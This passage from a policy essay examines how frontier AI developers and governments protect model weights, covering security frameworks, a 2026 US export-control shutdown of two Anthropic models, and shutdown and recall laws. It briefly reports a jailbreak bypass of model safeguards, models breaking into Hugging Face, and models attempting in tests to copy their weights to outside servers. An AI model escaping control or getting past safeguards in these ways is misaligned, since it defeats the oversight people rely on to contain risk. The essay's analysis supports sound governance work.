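- Out of scope were state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and employees who have access to those systems or can request it.

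Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Staff laptops run only approved software. Cloud companies that host the models must apply equivalent controls. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the planned minimum of 5%.

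Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief who had already broken in would struggle to copy a model before being detected. Its report does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take days or months.

### Why insiders and states fell outside

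In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), a changed footnote now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whoever they worked for. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who can get access to the systems that process the weights, so the standard still covers only the employees least able to steal them.

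Anthropic reasoned that the danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much.

This underrates a public leak. One employee with a copy can give everyone the model without its safeguards, and the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model probably both began with someone who had legitimate access. A jailbreak is a smaller loss than a leak, because Anthropic expects to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. The two-person rule does make insider theft harder in practice, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be hard enough.

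It left out the most capable states on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for Opus 4 and biological weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists has little to learn from a model that helps beginners. It is much less convincing for Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding unknown software flaws would be useful to any intelligence agency. The argument also covers only what the state itself would do with a stolen copy, although an official could sell it or lose it to another thief.

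The exclusion of "about ten" non-state groups is also likely to become less adequate over time. Anthropic meant groups that can devise new attacks using flaws nobody else knows about. As AI makes such attacks easier, more groups will be able to devise them, and the same wording will exclude more attackers.

### What became of Anthropic's security commitments

In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that structure in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

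Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, though the specific measures may change. For more dangerous models, it separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's plans fall furthest short of its recommendations for the industry on models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It recommends protecting these models to roughly RAND's SL4, enough to stop the routine operations of the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It also recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, together with controls on insiders, including the chief executive. But it says it "cannot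 unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations.

It does promise to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and it has not matched them.

Anthropic sets out its more ambitious security plans in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic (2026) wants central records of all its critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by the models themselves. This would help against the insiders whom ASL-3 did not cover. Anthropic aims to finish a wider programme to harden its systems by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, so this capability might arrive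 months before the security work is finished.

Anthropic mostly checks itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve. A report needs an outside reviewer only if it both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the security works.

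Self-reporting has revealed some embarrassing facts. In a Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block biological questions. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

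### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties each threshold to a level on RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+" (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups) for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

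Google DeepMind justifies its security level for models that could help with weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from them have low or medium resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal them. This reasoning holds only if every thief keeps the copy. If criminals trade copies or someone posts one online, a person with no hacking skills can get a stolen model.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still considers security above SL2+ probably unwarranted, because automated defence and "social adaptation as a response to exfiltration" could limit the damage, and tighter security would slow innovation. But people can adapt to a theft only if they know about it, and a government with a secret copy would hide the theft. Automated defence also requires defenders to have a comparable model, and the framework contains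 no promise to give them one.

These levels are only recommendations. Google can go ahead with weaker security if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all settle at the same low level.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity welcomes the move from SL2 to SL2+ but finds outside accountability weak. Google says it may involve external parties as needed, but it does not specify when, or who inside the company can block a release.

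### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. The company may release a model with "High" capability only after sufficiently minimising the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

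When OpenAI rewrote this framework in 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called on the company to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. The post also asked for outside audits, or at least statements that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed. Unless OpenAI names the attackers, outsiders cannot judge whether its security is sufficient.

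In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework cites common certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and advises encrypting unreleased weights. Auditors who award those certificates check that a company manages security in an orderly way, but don't test whether it could keep out a state attacker.

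In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model to reach the stricter threshold, Critical, for cyberattacks. The company plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.

### The EU Code's security commitments

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models and requires each signatory to write a safety framework much like the companies' own. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a framework, based mainly on this chapter.

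A signatory of the Code must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. On a natural reading, the Code therefore rules out Anthropic's 2025 approach to the extent that it left out insiders with access. The Code does not clearly require protection against the most capable states, because the company decides which other attackers to expect. An appendix lists suitable measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds the weights.

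The duty to guard a model lapses if a more capable model is available for public download. This makes sense when the better model was released openly, since a thief has little reason to steal a weaker model than the one available for free. But leaked weights shared by torrent are arguably available for public download too. If one developer's best model leaked, other developers might be free to relax security for every weaker model, including those that had not leaked.

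| Framework | Attacker assumed | Protection promised | Who checks | What follows from a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Under ASL-3, most attackers except targeted state operations and insiders with access | ASL-3 or better; SL4 only as advice to the industry | Anthropic, with limited outside review | No set response; changes to protections go into the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | For misuse, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | SL2+ for misuse, SL3 or SL4 for AI research, all as recommendations | Google's internal bodies | Google may revise its risk assessment and safeguards |
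| OpenAI | Not spelt out | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Internal advisers, leadership and a board committee | General incident response |
| EU Code | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | Whatever meets the company's own security goal | The European Commission's AI Office | A report to the AI Office within five days of discovery |

The measures in these texts should give real protection against criminal groups. They are weaker against a public leak where they leave out insiders, and they give almost no assurance against a state secretly copying the weights. None of the texts calls for SL5, the level intended to withstand a state's top-priority operations, so a company could follow every recommendation and still lose its weights to a government that made stealing them a top priority.

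### Cost, slower research and the need for government help

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is a rare account of the delays and computing power that tighter security can require. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reports, it halted some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. In mid-August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting to move to safer systems. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Much of the new security was meant to contain dangerous models, but isolating them from the internet also makes their weights harder to steal.

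OpenAI had finished GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the delay was evidently manageable. Rebuilding systems in a hurry is probably also more disruptive than designing them securely from the start. Neither point shows that a company could manage SL5, which would require much more.

Anthropic has been testing how extreme security would affect its work. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and postponed the first phase's deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), by October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical security.

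Companies also argue that they cannot stop a state by themselves. In February, Anthropic said in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its post on version 3.0, that protection at the highest level would need help from national security agencies. This is a strong argument, because a company cannot run an intelligence service's background checks or learn what foreign agencies are planning. It explains why a company might not promise SL5, but not why it should say so little about how far below SL5 it is.

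Anthropic and Google DeepMind add that strict security at one company does little good if others don't match it. For example, suppose four laboratories have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If one laboratory made theft impossible, the chance would fall only to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

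The argument fails when one laboratory is well ahead, as Anthropic believed it was with Mythos Preview. A thief who wants that capability can then steal it only from the leader, so the leader's own security matters most. Anthropic recognises this in its promise to delay when it is ahead, but the promise covers only models that can automate AI research.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. GovAI sees some merit in the change, since a company that admits its limits is better than one that makes promises it won't keep. GovAI also warns that the reports still come from the company itself, and that competitors may weaken their own frameworks in response.

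GovAI is probably right that the old promise would have failed under pressure. But Mowshowitz's objection is more serious for anyone whose plans depend on secrecy. A government that bases a licensing or export rule on weights being safe needs to know which attackers could take them. Anthropic's narrow 2025 standard specified this more precisely than the current policy does for future models.

### Whether a theft can reopen a release decision

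The inversion argument against staged release is that a developer should give more defenders access once criminals have a copy of the weights. None of these texts provides for this wider access.

Google DeepMind comes closest, because it may revise its risk assessments and safeguards after an incident and considers what other publicly available models can do. After a public leak, staff could argue that the hosted model now adds little risk and that more people should have it. But Google DeepMind also requires stronger safeguards when attempts to misuse models of this kind are common. If criminals were trading copies, attempts would rise, and the company might tighten safeguards on the hosted model just when honest users most needed it.

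Under a similar provision, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another company releases a risky model without strong safeguards, after confirming that the risk has changed, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. The same logic would apply to a leaked model, but the provision covers releases by rivals, not theft.

Under Anthropic's policy, a new and more capable model can trigger an analysis between Risk Reports, but the theft of a model does not. Anthropic could choose to act at once, but if it waited for the next regular report, up to six months might pass. By then, open-weight models might have nearly caught up with the stolen one.

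The EU Code at least ensures that an authority is told of any theft the company discovers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar rule for American law, which would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody has yet been harmed. Reporting a theft to a regulator does not by itself help a hospital that lacks the model, though the regulator could press the developer to widen access.

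The means to do this already exist. Since 2025 Anthropic has exempted vetted organisations from some of its classifiers, and it could prepare a list of more defenders to exempt if criminals obtained a copy of a model. Agreeing on the evidence of a theft is harder. A developer that wanted more customers could use a suspected theft as an excuse to loosen its restrictions, and one worried about its reputation could deny a real theft. This is another reason to leave the judgement to an independent body.

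## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026: recall by switching off access

In June 2026 the US government in effect recalled two Anthropic models, a decision that a company safety framework leaves to the developer. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to shut both down within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

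### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models. At least five other companies also called officials.

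On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 pm.

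On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for about eighteen days, after only three days on sale.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. The government wanted to strengthen its defences before allowing the release of any model at that level.

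Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws. In Anthropic's tests, other models also reproduced Fable 5's exploit code. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not withdraw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

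Anthropic's account of the bypass is better supported than the government's, although the company was defending its own product. Anthropic named the models it had tested, whereas the government has not published its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. But he referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extremely strong.

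The government may have been worried about more than the bypass. The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

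Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had never raised this with the company, according to Fortune (2026). If the officials were right, this was an access breach, which switching off the servers would end. Anthropic's tests of weaker models don't address this concern, because they measure what the bypass added and not who was using the model.

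### An export order about a hosted model

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations, can use such a letter to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. Kessler told the committee that the letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

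Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covers Canadians, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

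The order also relied on the concept of a "deemed export". The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The dispute is over whether a model releases any technology when it answers a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user sees the answer but not the weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions from between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

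Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can sometimes turn it back into source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary to develop cyberattack tools. That theory might support a ban on dangerous answers, but it is harder to apply to every use of a model by every foreigner, and the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

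Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees at Anthropic and not ordinary users. The law therefore applies most clearly to transfers of weights, but thieves would ignore the licence requirement.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the statute's notice procedure and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. Both challenges came too late to prevent the shutdown, because Anthropic had complied with the order within five hours of receiving it.

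### The conditions of return

The 26 June letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as also covering the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. For this group, Anthropic no longer had to check users' nationality, only which organisation they belonged to. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

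In the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he also reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He withdrew the controls four days later, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion.

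Anthropic's own account gives more detail. Besides adding the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, the company promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
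- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear which of these Commerce required and which Anthropic offered. A person familiar with the matter had already described the outcome to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told customers of the cloud company Vercel that Fable 5 was the same model as in June, with updated classifiers. Anthropic had therefore made the repair outside the weights, so it could not affect a copy of them taken before the shutdown.

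### Why one letter was enough

Commerce had to deal with only one company, Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. The company had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to go public. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it, as almost any large American company would.

Anthropic also knew where its models were running, although it did not control all the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, it runs them inside its own network, in accounts that the developers cannot enter. If this general practice applied to Fable 5, AWS had a usable copy that Anthropic could not switch off alone. On 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked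 Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

Microsoft's arrangement gave Anthropic more direct control. In April, Microsoft's documentation stated that Claude ran on infrastructure managed by Anthropic, as Meyer (2026) noted in *Clarification Need*, a post on a Microsoft forum. A later version runs on Microsoft's cloud, but Anthropic still operates the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. On 12 June, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming tools (GitHub, 2026). Google Cloud had also offered the model since launch day. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore access on all three companies' clouds, so Google and Microsoft had evidently cut it off too.

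The order worked because the weights were secret, and that secrecy depended on the small group of companies that hosted the models, not on Anthropic alone. Every host was easy to find and had good reason to cooperate. Each host only had to stop answering requests, without deleting its copy of the weights. This also made the shutdown easy to reverse, and access returned a day after Commerce lifted the controls.

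The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints and that a cloud service has none. This is true of controls based on nationality, since a foreign user can hide their location and an American can pass the model's answers to a foreigner. But the servers were an effective chokepoint for shutting the model down altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wanted a complete shutdown from the start, and that officials chose export law knowing Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off.

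### If somebody had already copied the weights

There is no public evidence that anyone stole the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But copying a model the size of Kimi K3 at 100 megabits a second takes 62 hours, which is less time than Fable 5 was on sale, and a thief could have started before the launch.

The order might not have stopped a slower theft that was still under way. At 10 megabits a second, the same file takes 26 days to copy, so a thief who started on launch day would have had roughly an eighth of it by the evening of 12 June, probably too little to be useful. But the letter restricted access to the models and, as far as its published terms show, did not require anyone to disconnect the machines that stored them, so a thief inside the network could have kept copying after customers lost access. To stop that, the order would have had to require Anthropic and its hosts to take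 the weights offline as well.

Even if the theft was already complete, the order would still have cut off all of Anthropic's customers from the two models. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the consumer model, Fable 5. They could fall back on weaker models such as Opus 4.8, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to change those products at short notice. The Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software lost access to it for at least two weeks.

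Lutnick's stated aim was to keep the models from military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order would have failed at this if one of those countries secretly had a copy of the weights. Its analysts could have kept using the copy during the shutdown, while American defenders went without Mythos 5. The order would still have denied the models to criminals and other governments that had no copy. The value of that depends on what the disputed bypass let users do. Anthropic said it gave them little that other models did not. If officials were right to fear something worse, the order was more valuable.

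Officials in Washington might not have noticed the failure, because the servers would have been off and Anthropic's logs would have shown no foreign use. BIS could then have concluded on 30 June that the risk of diversion had fallen enough to lift the controls, even though the diversion it feared had already happened. A government that relies on such an evaluation needs evidence about the security of the weights as well as the strength of the classifiers.

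If criminal groups had copies, those with the hardware to run them would still have had the model after the shutdown and could have sold access to others. The shutdown would have kept Fable 5 from criminals who could not afford the stolen version, but Fable 5's safeguards already limited what they could do with it. The order would mainly have held back defenders, as in the inversion argument against staged release. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, made a similar point, telling Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something.

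In that situation, the first letter should have included the exemption of 26 June. The administration had already approved a list of organisations for Mythos, so it could have let most of them keep Mythos 5 on 12 June while shutting out the public. It could then have added defenders outside the list as evidence of criminal use came in. This would have kept some pressure on Anthropic to repair Fable 5 without taking Mythos 5 away from the people most likely to be attacked.

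If the weights had leaked publicly, the order would have removed only the version with classifiers, monitoring and someone to report abuse to. The leaked version would have stayed available on people's own hardware or through hosting companies. Withdrawing Anthropic's service might have sent some ordinary customers to those hosts, particularly abroad, where the order gave customers no warning and no date for the service's return.

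Commerce could have sent further letters to American companies that hosted the leaked model, and the large ones would probably have obeyed. But BIS can only send an "is informed" letter to a company it can name, and new hosts could have appeared faster than officials found them. A host with no business in the United States would have had little to fear from the penalties. Hosts might also have had a legal defence, since the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. The Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly have used that exemption for Fable 5 itself, though it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a file that a thief had posted.

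## California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: shutdown and recall powers over copies the developer does not hold

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export law, which Congress did not write for shutting down AI models. California's legislature had tried to create a shutdown duty two years earlier, and the European Union's recall power took effect in August 2026. Both work through the developer, so neither does much about copies that others hold.

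### The full shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

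The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, as well as stopping "a covered model controlled by a developer" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The bill counts even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a stolen copy would have been one too. But the developer would not have controlled that copy, and so would have had no duty to be able to stop it.

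SB 1047's drafters expected that somebody might steal weights. The bill would have required security suited to the risk, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who combine several methods. If a theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have had to tell the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident. The developer might also have been liable for harm done with a stolen copy, because the bill covered harm materially enabled by a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, and poor security is arguably a fault in storage.

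SB 1047 would not have given any state agency a specific power to order a shutdown. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry one out, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but only for a breach of the bill's duties, and few of those duties applied to someone who stole a model. The term "developer" covered people who trained a covered model or spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one, and a thief needs to do neither. The bill would have been even harder to apply to a foreign government, because it defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body.

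### The dispute over open weights

The limit on the shutdown duty arose from a dispute over open-weight models. An early draft covered all copies and derivatives, without making clear whether that included copies held by others. A developer could avoid the duty by obtaining a "limited duty exemption", but only if it could rule out dangerous capabilities, even after later modification. A company that published its weights could not shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee how others would fine-tune them. Developers and investors who favoured open release argued that the bill would effectively ban it for large models.

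Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then amended it so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Amendments described in a California Assembly committee analysis also removed the exemption. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would still have been responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million. It might therefore have had to answer in court for someone else's version that it had no duty to shut down.

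This was a reasonable settlement for open release, because a duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control would in effect ban it. It left a gap for stolen weights that better wording could not have closed, since a developer cannot stop a machine it cannot reach. A legislature can only give the task to someone else, as SB 1047 did to a limited extent with the operators of large computing clusters. The narrower law that California adopted in 2025 has no shutdown duty.

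### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the power to a public authority, the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the last of these as the most extreme step. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, national authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

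A request from the Commission must be "necessary and appropriate". Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a court would probably expect evidence at least as strong. Before a request is made, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

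The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's law on product checks, which normally include at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. By comparison, Anthropic shut its models down in June within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

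Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed other parts of the Act but seems not to have changed this article, since the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none here. The Commission has begun to use its power to demand information under Article 91 and has sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Forkast. It does not appear to have recalled any model.

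The Article 93 power is poorly suited to stolen weights because it concerns the supply of models. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for payment. A government or criminal group that runs a stolen copy for its own purposes does not supply it to anyone. A hosting company that sells access to a leaked model does, but Article 93 applies to providers, broadly the companies that develop models and market them under their own names, and it is doubtful that such a host would count as one.

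The EU AI Act defines recall only for AI systems, the products built on models. Recall means any measure intended to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model can do this by refusing requests. If the weights have leaked, it can only ask people to delete the other copies.

### The Kill Switch Act and a ban on possession

Two bills that Congress has not passed would go further. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill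 switch bill* reports that refusing an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The abilities the bill lists, such as ending user access and stopping a model's operations, all concern the developer's own service. Its sponsors cite the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. A kill switch would have helped there, because OpenAI was running those models itself. It would not stop a model that had copied its weights to an outside server. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill, notes that models have attempted this in tests. Developers would also have to preserve the weights as evidence after an incident, so a model could remain worth stealing after its shutdown.

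Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its pause on advanced AI would start immediately for systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new federal department had staff and rules, as Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

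Models that already exist could still fall under another part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' press release says today's models have. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading fits the words it quotes. The sponsors may intend something milder for current models, because their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" as well as the destruction of superintelligence.

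Of these rules, only a ban on possession would apply directly to a thief. Someone holding a stolen copy with a precursor trait could go to prison for up to 20 years, and police could seize the copy before anyone had used it in an attack. But the ban would not help police find the copy, and it may not deter people who extort hospitals, since they already risk long sentences. It would probably help most after a public leak, by deterring hosting companies and hobbyists from keeping copies. The bill had no cosponsors before the November elections, according to Forkast.

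### Why product recalls work

When a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, it knows how many it made and can trace most of them through dealers and registration records. The carmaker cooperates because it wants to keep selling cars, and most owners cooperate because the brakes could kill them and the repair is free. Some owners never bring the car in, but each repair still leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road.

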